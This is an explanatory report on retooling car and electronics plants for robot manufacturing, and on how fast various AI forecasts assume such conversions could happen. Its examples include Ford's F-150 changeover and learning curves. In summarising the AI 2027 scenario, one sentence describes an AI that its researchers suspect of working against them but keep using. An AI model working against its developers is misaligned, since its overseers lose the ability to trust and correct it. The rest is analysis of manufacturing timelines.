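# Retooling automotive and electronics plants for robot manufacturing

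## What does it take to retool a factory?

Retooling a plant means replacing its tooling, the dies, moulds, fixtures and grippers that fit only one product, so that the plant can make something else. The building, power supply, cranes and many of the machines stay. Car makers retool whenever they bring out a new model. Converting a plant to a different kind of product is a rarer and bigger job, but it also starts with sorting the equipment into what can stay and what can't.

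Some forecasts of rapid AI progress depend on companies converting car factories to build robots by the million within a year or two of superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task). If conversion takes longer, such an AI would go longer than forecast with few machines to do physical work.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much equipment serves only particular products. General Motors' annual report for 2025 lists, at original cost, $25.8 billion of "special tools", which it defines as product-specific tools, dies, moulds and similar items, and $42.2 billion of machinery and equipment. GM writes off the special tools over 1 to 13 years and the machinery over 3 to 27, so a long-lived machine may well outlast several sets of tools. The true product-specific share may be higher than these figures suggest, because a robot cell laid out around one car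 body could easily be classed as machinery in the accounts.

### A car plant, stage by stage

A car factory generally has a body shop, a paint shop and a final assembly line (*Optimizing Car Resequencing on Mixed-Model Assembly Lines*, 2025). Many large plants also have a press shop, which shapes the sheet metal before it goes to the body shop.

In its online factory tour, Toyota divides stamping into four steps. A press forces a steel sheet into a die to shape it in three dimensions. A second stroke cuts off the surplus, and two more bend and pierce the panel to finish it. Each step takes about three seconds and 1,600 tons of pressure. The same press can make a different panel when fitted with a different die, but each die is specific to its panel. Toyota's toolmakers still adjust their dies by hand in steps of a thousandth of a millimetre.

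At its Munich plant, BMW Group (2026) uses a separate tool for each pressing step, some weighing up to 45 tonnes, and can change the tools on a press in three minutes. Several BMW plants have the same presses, so they can share tools. A press shop can therefore switch quickly between parts that BMW already makes. A new part takes far longer, because someone first has to design, cut and correct its tool.

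In the body shop, robots weld the panels into a shell. Toyota uses as many as 4,000 welds to join the floor, sides and roof, then adds more than 500 for strength. BMW's new body shop in Munich has about 800 robots and is around 98 percent automated. A welding robot is a general-purpose arm that engineers can program to follow a different path. The fixtures are harder to adapt. These are the frames and clamps that hold thin, springy sheet metal in exactly the right place while the robot welds it. A paper from RWTH Aachen University, *Approach to increase flexibility in automobile body shops through component-integrated fixture functions* (2020), describes them as rigid systems dedicated to specific body parts, so a change in a part's shape or size requires new fixtures. Setting them up is also slow, because a half-welded door flexes and a technician who corrects it at one point may shift it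 at another.

Manufacturers have found ways to make retooling easier. *The model-specific adaptable Flexible Geo Skid enables unrestricted model mix-up*, from the parts supplier and contract manufacturer Magna, presents a carrier for car bodies with a uniform base frame, onto which workers clamp mounts for each model. This lets unrelated cars share a line. It is about as flexible as a body shop gets, and the line can still only build cars. Reusing the robots saves money but less time than one might expect, because reused robots need the same configuration and testing as new ones, according to the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions.

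Paint comes next. Toyota washes the body, lowers it into a bath where an electric current makes rust-proofing paint stick to the steel, seals the joints, sprays on middle, colour and clear coats, and bakes the body at 150°C for 20 minutes. Nearly all of this equipment can handle different products, at least if they are shaped like cars. BMW kept the Munich paint shop it had opened in 2017 when it converted the plant and built a new body shop and a new assembly hall.

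In final assembly, the painted shell becomes a car. On Toyota's line, which is about a kilometre long, workers install roughly 3,000 parts in each vehicle. They remove the doors to make room, then install the wiring and ceiling liner, the engine, brakes and other underbody parts, the bumpers and tyres, and the glass and seats, before putting the doors back on. Other Toyota plants and more than a hundred suppliers deliver parts every day. People do most of the work. In Assembly Magazine, Reynolds of the robotics start-up Symbio says final assembly is less than 5 percent automated. That is a vendor's estimate, but it is far below the body shop's 98 percent. Reynolds attributes the low figure to fixtures and stop stations, which again suit specific models. Final assembly is the easiest stage to adapt because workers can learn a new product without anyone machining 45 tonnes of steel.

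Much of a car's value arrives at the car plant in parts made elsewhere. The electric motor for the car that BMW is bringing to Munich comes from Steyr in Austria, the battery from a new plant in Lower Bavaria, and the battery's cells from outside manufacturers. A company that converts a car plant therefore usually converts only the final stages of production.

Old plants also hold surprises. Staff make small changes for years and seldom record them, so the drawings no longer match the floor. *Automated data-driven creation of the Digital Twin of a brownfield plant* (2022) treats this as a main obstacle to planning a refit on a computer, since most existing plants have no complete and current model to plan with. (Brownfield means an existing site; a greenfield plant is one that a company builds from nothing on a new site.)

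### An electronics plant

A plant that makes phones or computers starts with circuit boards. A printer spreads solder paste through a stencil, placement machines set the chips and other components onto the paste, and an oven melts the solder to fix them in place. The same machines can make a new board with a new stencil, different reels of components and a new program. Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal cases out of aluminium. These tools can cut other parts too, but each part design needs its own fixtures to grip it, and each plastic case design needs its own mould.

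Workers do final assembly mostly by hand, at benches or along a slow conveyor, with small jigs to hold the product. The last stage is testing, which requires different connectors, fixtures and software for each product. Overall, an electronics plant has a larger share of general-purpose equipment than a car plant, and a person can often carry its product-specific pieces.

### The parts of a humanoid

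A humanoid is a robot with two arms, hands, and legs or a mobile base, meant to do human physical work. It has a battery, an onboard computer, sensors such as cameras and force sensors, and a frame, usually of light metal with plastic covers. One or more actuators move each joint. An actuator usually combines a motor, sensors, electronics, and a mechanism that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into motion a limb can use. That mechanism may be a reducer, a precision gearbox that reduces speed to increase torque, or a planetary roller screw, a threaded device that turns rotation into strong straight-line motion. The hands are the most intricate part because they fit many small joints into little space.

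In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimate that a typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. They think dexterous hands could triple that number or more. They regard cameras, batteries and wiring as plentiful and reducers as the part most likely to run short.

A humanoid robot has no large welded steel shell, so a converted car plant would remove its dies and welding fixtures and have little use for its presses, body shop and most of its paint shop. Much more of final assembly would carry over, including the hall, the conveyors, the parts deliveries and a workforce used to building complicated products at a steady pace. Actuators would arrive from another plant, much as engines do now, and their supply would limit how many robots the converted line could build.

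### Four periods

People who talk about how long a conversion takes may have any of four periods in mind, and they often don't say which.

The longest of the usual measures of retooling time runs from the company's decision to the start of production, when the line turns out its first saleable unit. Units built for testing don't count. BMW's new battery plant in Lower Bavaria produced its first test batteries at the end of 2025, with series production scheduled for October 2026, so BMW could have announced a "first battery" some ten months before the start of production. Tesla's Shanghai plant, the best-known fast build in the industry, went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, by Denain and Rivière's account. That figure excludes the time between the decision and groundbreaking, and between trial production and the first car for a customer.

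Changeover downtime is the time when a line makes nothing because crews are refitting it. A company with enough money and space can cut it almost to zero by building the new line next to the old one. BMW did this in Munich, where it announced in 2020 that it would move engine production out and put a new assembly hall in its place. The plant kept making up to 1,000 vehicles a day during the project, so downtime was close to zero, but production of the new car was planned to start in August 2026, about six years after the announcement.

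The ramp is the climb in output from the start of production to the planned rate. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) explains that the ramp takes time because the factory's staff do not yet understand the new process well, so they work slowly and produce many defective units. They learn by running experiments, but experiments stop production just when each unit sells for the most. Managers therefore have to choose between making more now and learning to make more later. Terwiesch and Bohn count the ramp from the end of development, a little before the first saleable unit.

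Lead time is the wait between ordering a machine, tool or part and having it ready for use. A conversion involves hundreds of these waits, but most run side by side, so the project takes less time than their sum. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps, determines the project's shortest possible duration. A gripper that arrives late doesn't delay the project if it still arrives before it is needed.

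Design capacity is also easily confused with actual output. Design capacity is the output a line was built to reach, and actual output is what it makes now. RoboFab, the humanoid factory of the American company Agility Robotics, has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500, or 1.5 to 5 percent of the target, and their projections assume it will reach at most about 60 percent. A mature car plant can run much closer to its limit. BMW's Munich paint shop can handle up to 1,000 bodies a day, and the plant builds nearly that many cars. Capacity utilisation, the usual measure of how close a plant runs to its limit, is actual output divided by the output the plant could sustain.

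### One invented plant

Suppose the owner of a plant that makes 20,000 cars a month decides to build humanoids there instead, with a design capacity of 10,000 a month. Engineers spend six months settling the design and placing orders. The slowest tool takes twelve months to arrive, and the plant keeps making cars until then. The line then stops for three months while crews remove the old equipment and install and test the new. The first saleable robot comes off the line as soon as it restarts, and output climbs steadily over fifteen months to full capacity.

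| Period | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time of the slowest tool | month 6 | month 18 | 12 months |
| Changeover downtime | month 18 | month 21 | 3 months |
| Decision to start of production | month 0 | month 21 | 21 months |
| Ramp | month 21 | month 36 | 15 months |

The plant manager, who worries about the time without output, can honestly call this a three-month conversion. The finance director, counting from the board's decision to the full rate, can just as honestly call it a three-year one. Two years after the decision the line has been running for three months and is up to 2,000 robots a month. It has made about 3,000 in all, while the company's brochure gives its capacity as 120,000 a year. (Real ramps tend to start more slowly than a straight line, so 3,000 is generous.)

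In this example, getting the slowest tool delivered sooner saves more time than shortening the downtime. If crews work around the clock and halve the downtime, the project ends six weeks sooner. If the slowest tool arrives in six months instead of twelve, the project ends six months sooner, provided that no other item then becomes the slowest.

Published estimates also need to be sorted by whether they measure the shutdown alone or the whole time from decision to start of production. Denain and Rivière think that a full retool of an American assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months, and they use this as the whole delay before new capacity comes online. That would be quick for the time from decision to start of production, but ordinary for a shutdown. If they mean the shutdown alone, the real delay also includes the time the company spent designing the product and waiting for its tools.

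## How fast do AI scenarios assume factories can be converted?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed forecasts of such a conversion, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. The story splits into two endings in late 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them, while in the "slowdown" ending it shuts that AI down and builds safer ones. In both endings, robot factories are running at scale during 2028.

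In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI is far better than the best humans in every field by mid-2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual bureaucratic requirements. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers take instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

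The slowdown ending describes in more detail how OpenBrain gets its factories. In February 2028 the company has an AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, though superintelligence is still two months away. The AI designs robots very quickly, so progress is limited by the time it takes to buy and assemble equipment, then build and ship the machines. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the US builds about a million cars a month, and estimate that a tenth of its car factories, once converted, "might" make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying factories with a fraction of a percent of its equity, or tens of billions of dollars. The factories' owners expect huge profits and are eager to join in, and the government backs the company.

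Total output of the new robots is then on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. These include humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and many can't move around. The converted tenth of the American car industry would supply only a tenth of the total, and it's unclear where the other 900,000 a month would come from.

### Five times faster than in wartime

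Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that assembly lines in their scenario are converted faster than any in history. They find this plausible because superintelligences would direct the work at every level. In another footnote, they estimate that the conversion is about five times as fast as car factories' switch to planes and tanks in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain.

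AI 2027 doesn't give a length for the wartime conversions or explain which of the four periods it divides by five, but its dates imply a length. The slowdown ending allows four or five months, from February 2028 to the middle of the year, which implies a wartime conversion of 20 to 25 months. In the race ending, if the zones open around mid-2028, production reaches the million-a-month rate about six months later, which implies 30 months. These times run from the decision to high output, so the factor of five has to apply to everything in between, including the tool orders and the ramp, and not only to refitting.

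In the slowdown ending, the zones are running by May 2028, three months after OpenBrain starts buying factories and one month after superintelligence arrives. Three months is short even for the period when a line is shut down for conversion. The scenario attributes the speed to superintelligent direction, but most of the work would fall to AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

The online version of *AI 2027* still had the same robot figures in 2026. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a person can), and their medians fell between 2028 and 2035. If AGI comes later, the robot factories come later too, but the gap between the two stays just as short. A delay might make the conversion somewhat easier, since robot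 makers would have longer to grow first.

Kokotajlo and colleagues make a separate claim about growth after the conversion. They expect the economy inside the zones would double in about a year if it had to rely on itself, and sooner because it can trade with everyone else. They largely agree with an account by Forethought, a research organisation, and add a rough calculation of their own. Using the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building, they estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs well under a million tons. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But that is the output of a car plant already running at full rate. A robot economy would also need to make the presses, moulds and machine tools for its next factory, and then bring that factory up to full production.

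### A billion robots a year

Other forecasts go much higher. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that superhuman AI would have plenty of intelligence but too little physical labor. He said industrial robot makers were too small to fill the gap, since they built hundreds of thousands of machines a year and took in tens of billions of dollars, while car makers built over 60 million cars and took in more than two trillion dollars. If converted car plants produced the same mass of machines as before, Shulman said, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He said robots would be doing more physical work than people in less than a year, and their number would then double in a matter of months.

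Shulman gave no figure for how long the conversion would take, remarking only that the wartime conversion took several years without superhuman managers. His "less than a year" seems to exclude most of the conversion time. A robot running around the clock works about as many hours as four people on 40-hour weeks, so a billion robots would roughly match four billion workers. To build that many within a year, the plants would have to operate at nearly full rate from the first month.

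He did point out that a company doubling its factory capacity every year has to recover the price of a factory from one year's output instead of ten, which could raise its capital costs tenfold. He expected better technology, larger scale and the elimination of most wages to offset this. Converting an existing plant avoids part of this cost because the building already exists.

In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the host Rob Wiblin objected that large, complex organisms reproduce slowly, so a large, complex economy might too. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food and learning. Chickens bred for meat and given unlimited food grow larger than wild adults within six weeks. Every child has to learn from scratch, whereas a company can copy a trained AI. This answers the objection for energy and skill,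 but not for the time a factory spends waiting for its dies. Shulman thought it more likely than not that a transition of this general kind would begin within 20 years.

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), also estimated that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, "perhaps in under five years". He started from about 10,000 humanoids a year and, like Shulman, compared the weight of robots with the weight of cars. He assumed that robots would be good enough to replace people in many physical jobs, and cheap enough that customers would want a billion of them every year, but not that AI would speed up the conversion. He guessed that with a superintelligence's help, the scale-up could go 2 to 10 times faster than historical experience would allow. Without the car factories, he expected it to take far longer. Even if output doubled every year,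 getting from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years.

Comparing weights gives a number of robots but not a timeline. Todd's figure of five years seems to come from his remark that wartime car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". He asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible the idea was.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the 2027 scenario's lead author, replied to Todd with two guesses. He too estimated that production could grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in about five years with a wartime level of effort but no superintelligence. If superintelligence directed every step and governments waived red tape, he expected production to reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving. He imagined an AI that spends a week studying two decades of data from car and robot makers, then draws up a plan for refitting factories to make about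 a million robots a year. The plan would take six months to carry out.

The five-year guess doesn't fit Kokotajlo's own description of the wartime record. His impression was that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years and then slowed to roughly doubling each year. If robot output started at 10,000 a year, rose tenfold in each of two years and then doubled in each of the next three, it would reach 8 million a year, less than 1% of a billion. Reaching a billion would take tenfold growth five years in a row, and Todd acknowledged in the same exchange that the war economies had not quite managed that.

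The published scenario is much more cautious than this reply. Its 12 million robots a year are about an eightieth of a billion, and many of them aren't humanoids.

### Without superintelligence

Denain and Rivière, writing in April 2026, deliberately exclude superintelligence and robots that help build more robots. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, that demand and money are then practically unlimited, and that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers expand production. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity, so they assume slower growth, to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

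One estimate for the end of 2030 is based on past surges in demand, such as those for American tanks and fighter planes in the Second World War and for drones in the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. A similar rise would bring production of humanoid robots to between 10 and 30 million a year.

Their other estimate, based on factories and parts, is lower. Building capacity would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth. They conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

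Conversion plays only a modest role in this. Denain and Rivière think that Chinese companies could build a new factory in 6 to 9 months if cost were no constraint. They assume that retooling an American car plant would take about as long, so there would be little point in converting old plants in China. In most Western countries, where a new factory takes two years or more, conversion could save over a year. But reducers would still be in short supply. Current world output is enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming no reducers go to other customers.

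The slowest forecast comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk about when AI could keep itself going without people, which would include running the mines, power plants and chip factories. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. Lee says that once someone has a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a human, it will probably take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

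That figure is the number of robots in use, so it must be converted to a yearly rate to compare it with the other forecasts. It averages 5 to 100 million robots a year over the period, with fewer at the start and more at the end. Lee's timeline also starts late, because it begins with a prototype that he doesn't believe exists yet.

His reasons have little to do with retooling. He argues that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food. When he visited six years before the debate, the hardware worked and needed no major breakthrough, and he expected the robots to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, perhaps because of repair costs and thin margins. Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids' software is worse than their hardware. If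 so, better software could make existing designs useful, and the companies already building them would have a head start.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Starting point | Robots a year | Time allowed | Superintelligence assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast | Existing car and robot industries | 1 billion | None given for the conversion | Yes |
| Todd | 10,000 humanoids a year | 1 billion | Perhaps under 5 years | No |
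| Kokotajlo's reply to Todd | 10,000 humanoids a year | 1 billion | About 5 years | No |
| Kokotajlo's reply to Todd | 10,000 humanoids a year | 1 billion | About 1 year after superintelligence | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Special economic zones, 2028 | 12 million, all kinds | By the end of 2028 | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A tenth of US car factories, February 2028 | 1.2 million | No separate date | Yes, from April 2028 |
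| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | All new robot production, February 2028 | 12 million, all kinds | By mid-2028 | Yes, from April 2028 |
| Denain and Rivière | 200,000 humanoids a year, end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable; 5–10 million plausible; over 15 million with luck | 3 years | No |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | A working prototype, not yet built | 5–100 million on average | 10–20 years | No |

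### What they disagree about

The scenarios' figures range from about a million to a billion robots a year. Different assumptions about how fast crews can refit a factory account for surprisingly little of that range.

Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from how many robots they assume a converted car plant could make. *AI 2027* assumes one robot per car. Shulman and Todd convert by weight, which gives roughly ten or more robots per car. Denain and Rivière use floor space and get close to one robot per car, with about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year against 0.1 cars, assuming that RoboFab reaches 60 percent of its target. At one robot per car, converting the world's car production of about 90 million a year would yield 90 million robots a year. So even if Todd were exactly right about the five years, his figure of a billion robots could still be ten times too high.

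The word "robot" is also ambiguous. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. If those count, annual robot production passed 12 million some time ago. Kokotajlo and colleagues obviously mean something more capable, but they don't give the share of humanoids, which matters because a bolted-down assembly machine needs very different parts from a walking robot with two hands.

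Lee disagrees with the others mostly about quality and demand. He accepts that the cost of a good robot will fall fairly predictably once companies are mass-producing it. But he doubts whether a robot that breaks down every week would be worth buying when a simpler machine with a person beside it can do the job. Todd also expects lower demand if robots do the work badly, which he thinks likely at first. If Lee is right, shortening a conversion from two years to six months would make little difference, because few companies would want to convert.

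In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck. One kind slows AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and the other slows the use of AI in the economy, such as the time it takes to build a factory. He describes the scenario as an argument against the first kind. A reader could therefore accept its account of superintelligence arriving quickly and still think that factories take years to build.

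The clearest disagreement about conversion speed is between *AI 2027* and Denain and Rivière, but a fivefold difference in speed accounts for most of the gap. Denain and Rivière allow human managers three years to reach a plausible 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. If everything in their scenario went five times faster, that would take about seven months. This is close to the race ending of *AI 2027*, which has 12 million robots of all kinds about half a year after the special economic zones open. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because Denain and Rivière didn't try to model superintelligence.

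But the scenario's seven months also have to cover the suppliers. To supply 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, reducer makers would have to expand their output 10 to 20 times in that period, which would require their own new machine tools and trained staff. If superintelligence sped up the conversion of car plants but reducer makers still needed two or three years, the converted lines would be idle for most of that time for lack of parts.

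## How long does a car plant need to launch a new model?

An established car maker takes roughly four years to bring a new model from concept to launch, and the fastest Chinese makers take about two. For most of that time the plant goes on building the old model, and the line may stop for only a few weeks. Car companies retool for new models more often than for anything else, so a model launch is a good benchmark for converting a plant to build robots. If a plant needs a year to prepare for another car, it would be unlikely to be ready for a robot in three months.

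### From approval to the first saleable car

A vehicle programme starts when managers approve a budget, a target price and a launch date. Engineers then develop the car, mostly on computers, until the design freeze, when they stop changing shapes and dimensions except to correct serious faults. Toolmakers need the freeze because they can't finish a die for a panel whose shape may still change. In practice, companies order the tools that take longest to make before they have settled every detail, and accept that they will have to rework some of those tools.

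While the toolmakers work, engineers build test cars. Companies use different names for these builds and sometimes merge them, but the usual order is roughly this:

| Build | How the company makes the cars | What engineers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | By hand, mostly with parts from temporary tools | Faults in the design, such as a weak joint that fails in a crash test or after a winter of salt |
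| Tool trial | In a workshop, with parts from the production tools | Parts that don't fit, such as a panel that springs back after pressing and leaves a gap |
| Line pilot | On the production line, slowly, with the regular workers | Faults in the process, such as a bolt that nobody can reach or a job too long for its station |
| Rate trial | On the line at full speed for a shift or more | Machines that break down and suppliers that can't keep up |

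Faults take more work to fix the later they turn up. Moving a bolt hole in a computer model takes minutes, but moving it after the tool trial may mean recutting a die. The line pilot also can't start until the new equipment is in place, so a company can't do all of its testing in advance.

A new model takes about 24 months from concept to launch at China's new electric-car makers and 40 to 50 months or more at other companies, according to McKinsey's *Automotive product development*. S&P Global's *China Speed and OEM responsiveness in crash performance and repairability* puts the conventional cycle at four to five years. The consultancy AlixPartners found a shorter average of 20 months for Chinese electric-car start-ups, as reported in TechNode's *Global automakers must be agile in China over next five years* (2025). World Auto Forum's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla* reports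 that some all-new or redesigned models take as little as 18 months.

These figures probably don't all start from the same point. In another release, AlixPartners (2025) said that AI tools for design and testing could cut up to eight months from a typical five-year cycle, closing about a third of the gap to the best Chinese makers. That would make the gap about two years and the Chinese cycle about three years, much longer than 20 months. The claim that Chinese makers take about half as long as their rivals is safer than any particular number of months.

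For Japan, the most useful figure comes from Nissan. Its finance chief, Jérémie Papin, told reporters that there is an "incompressible time" of about 12 months between digital models and physical production, according to the technology site TechSpot. This is one executive's rule of thumb, but it covers the stage that matters most for a conversion. Even if an AI designed a robot in an afternoon, the plant would still need tools, test builds and a line pilot. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows three months between OpenBrain's first factory purchases and working robot zones.

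Chinese carmakers save time partly by testing less. Stephen Dyer of AlixPartners told TechSpot that they have flatter hierarchies and are open to bypassing full validation if necessary. Chinese carmakers launched a record 167 models in 2025, but Caixin Global's *Chinese Automakers' Need for Speed Comes With a Price* (2026) links the pace to more reliability problems and to profit margins of 4.1 percent. From 2027, Chinese regulators will require at least 15,000 km of reliability testing for electric and plug-in hybrid cars. The rule won't delay launches much, since a test car covering 600 km a day would finish in 25 days.

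### Ford's aluminium truck

Ford's F-150 pickup is a good test of how fast a company can retool when it has a strong reason to hurry. Ford was selling at least 60,000 trucks a month in 2014, when it replaced the F-150's steel body with an aluminium one. The truck kept a separate frame made mostly of steel. SAE International's *Assembling aluminum vehicles in volume* (2014) explains that Ford had to keep spot welding for the frame and add a far more complex process for joining aluminium. The new body shops used rivets and structural adhesives.

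Ford started training workers in May 2013, some 15 months before the line stopped, with more than 400 hours of courses, according to Automotive Fleet's *Ford Trains 8,000 on Aluminum F-150 Production* (2015). It also built test bodies for a year at three sites in Michigan, then took the machinery apart and shipped it to its truck plant in Dearborn, according to SunCruiser Media's *Getting new F-150 up and running*. Even so, a Barclays analyst reported a delay, which The Truth About Cars' *Barclay's Report Confirms TTAC's Story About F-150 Aluminum Difficulties* (2014) put at up to three months. The analyst thought the likely causes included trouble with stamping and riveting.

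In 2014, Ford planned to convert its Dearborn truck plant from the steel F-150 to the aluminum one in eight weeks, a changeover that would normally take 16, according to Michigan Public's *Biggest model transition in Ford history begins Friday* (2014). It spent $359 million at Dearborn and a similar amount at its second F-150 plant, in Kansas City. Workers at Dearborn tore out equipment behind the last steel truck as it left the line on 23 August. *Ford races to rebuild truck plant for aluminum F-150* (Priddle, 2014) describes crews stripping and rebuilding the body shop one section at a time. They had already made the big changes to the paint shop and the final trim line while the plant was running. Some 1,500 tradespeople and contractors worked around the clock, and 1,100 truckloads of equipment were due in the first week.

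Press reports put the downtime at four to 13 weeks. The 13 weeks are the total Ford announced in January 2014, with 11 at Dearborn and two at Kansas City, according to WardsAuto's *Ford Posts Best Annual Result in Decade*. Three of Dearborn's weeks fell in the first quarter, and an analyst in Lincoln Daily News thought Ford was more likely using them to reduce its stock of trucks than to prepare for the new model. That leaves eight weeks for the changeover, with five in the third quarter, according to a Ford statement carried by Automotive World, and three in the fourth, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Weak Ford Earnings Reflect a Big Bet on Aluminum F-150* (2014).

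The four-week figure comes from the plan to bring two of Dearborn's three crews back on 22 September. They would start with pre-production trucks, so for about a month the plant would be staffed and running but would have no trucks to sell.

Kansas City kept building the steel truck until the end of the year, which kept dealers supplied. Ford's release, reprinted as MotorwayAmerica's *Kansas City Assembly comes on line building all-new Ford F-150* (2015), says the company spent 13 weeks upgrading the plant and installed more than 500 new robots in its body shop. The line was down for only about a month of those 13 weeks. Ford had expected the changeover to go faster in Kansas City than in Dearborn, where many of the processes had already been proved.

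| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | Worker training begins |
| 23 August 2014 | Dearborn builds its last steel truck |
| 22 September 2014 | Two crews due back to build pre-production trucks |
| 20 October 2014 | Construction due to finish, third crew due back |
| November 2014 | Dearborn starts shipping aluminium trucks |
| March 2015 | Official start of production at Kansas City |
| Early June 2015 | Full production |
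| End of September 2015 | Ford's forecast for normal dealer stocks |

The ramp took much longer than the stoppage. Ford had scheduled Dearborn to reach full line speed by the end of 2014, but *Ford's disappointing quarter to be offset* (Levin, 2015) reported in late April that neither plant would get there until later that year. Both reached full production in early June, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Ford posts largest quarterly profit in history* (2015). More than nine months passed between the last steel truck and full production, and Dearborn's eight weeks of downtime made up about a fifth of that time.

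Ford didn't publish one total for the trucks it lost, but plant capacity gives a rough estimate. The two plants can build more than 700,000 F-150s a year. If they split this evenly, each builds about 6,700 a week, so Ford lost around 54,000 trucks during the eight-week changeover at Dearborn. All 13 weeks of downtime in 2014 come to nearly 90,000, although the plants would have closed for some of those weeks anyway. Ford lost more trucks during the slow ramp-up. Its finance chief said in the *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015) that deliveries of F-150s to dealers in the second quarter of 2015 were down 25,000 from a year earlier.

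After Ford had rebuilt two body shops to handle a difficult new metal, a shortage of steel frames slowed production. The Kentucky plant that made the truck's frames couldn't keep up, and Ford reportedly cancelled overtime at both assembly plants, according to *Ford F-150 Production Has Hit Another Snag*. Assembly Magazine's *Parts Shortage Slows Ford F-150 Production* (2015) reported that Ford was still looking for frames in August.

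Ford's 1927 changeover shows why advance preparation matters. Henry Ford stopped making the Model T before his company had developed a successor. The changeover took six months and reportedly cost $1 million a day in lost sales, according to WardsAuto, and Chevrolet overtook Ford for the first time.

### Why output climbs slowly

Ford's trouble was fairly ordinary. *The Impact of New Product Introduction on Plant Productivity* (Gopal, Goyal and colleagues, 2013) used data on North American car plants from 1999 to 2007. It estimated that a launch reduced a plant's productivity by 12 to 15 percent on average, at a cost of $42 million to $53 million. Most of these launches were much less ambitious than a switch to aluminium, let alone to making robots.

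Economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied what happens inside a plant during those weeks, using a year of detailed production records from one large car maker's assembly plant. Chicago Booth, Syverson's business school, says in a summary of their 2012 working paper that the company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line, installed new machines and reorganised workers into teams, so almost everyone was starting again. The researchers left out the first few weeks, when the plant made a few prototypes, and began with the first week it built more than 100 cars.

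Average defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks, and much more slowly after that. A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had watched the first shift for only a week and were probably less experienced, yet they made fewer defects from the start, apparently because the plant had already changed the line to fix problems the first shift found. Teams wrote problems on a whiteboard, managers visited about every two weeks, and together they moved tools or changed the order of jobs. Absences also hardly affected quality, which fits this explanation.

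The worst 20 percent of stations produced 90 percent of the defects, and the same stations had problems on both shifts.

But the lessons didn't transfer well to other cars. When the plant added two more models built on the same platform (the shared structure and main mechanical parts under the body), each began with a high defect rate. Defects on the existing cars also rose briefly because staff were busy with the new model.

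Researchers often describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve:

*y* = *aQ*ᵇ

Here *y* is the labour hours or defects for the latest unit, *a* is the figure for the first unit, *Q* is the number of units built so far, and *b* is a negative number that sets how fast *y* falls as output grows. If the first robot takes 1,000 hours of labour and the hours fall by 20 percent each time total output doubles, *b* is about −0.32. The second robot then takes 800 hours, the fourth 640, the thousandth about 108 and the ten-thousandth about 52. Labour per robot falls by about 892 hours over the first thousand robots and by only about 56 more over the next 9,000.

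Learning depends partly on the number of units built, which is an argument for converting large plants. A line making 10,000 robots a month would build its thousandth in about three days, while Agility, at its estimated rate of 150 to 500 a year, would need two to seven years. But volume alone doesn't get a plant through the expensive early period, because someone still has to find the cause of each fault and change the line. At the plant Levitt, List and Syverson studied, the managers visited every two weeks regardless of how many cars it had built.

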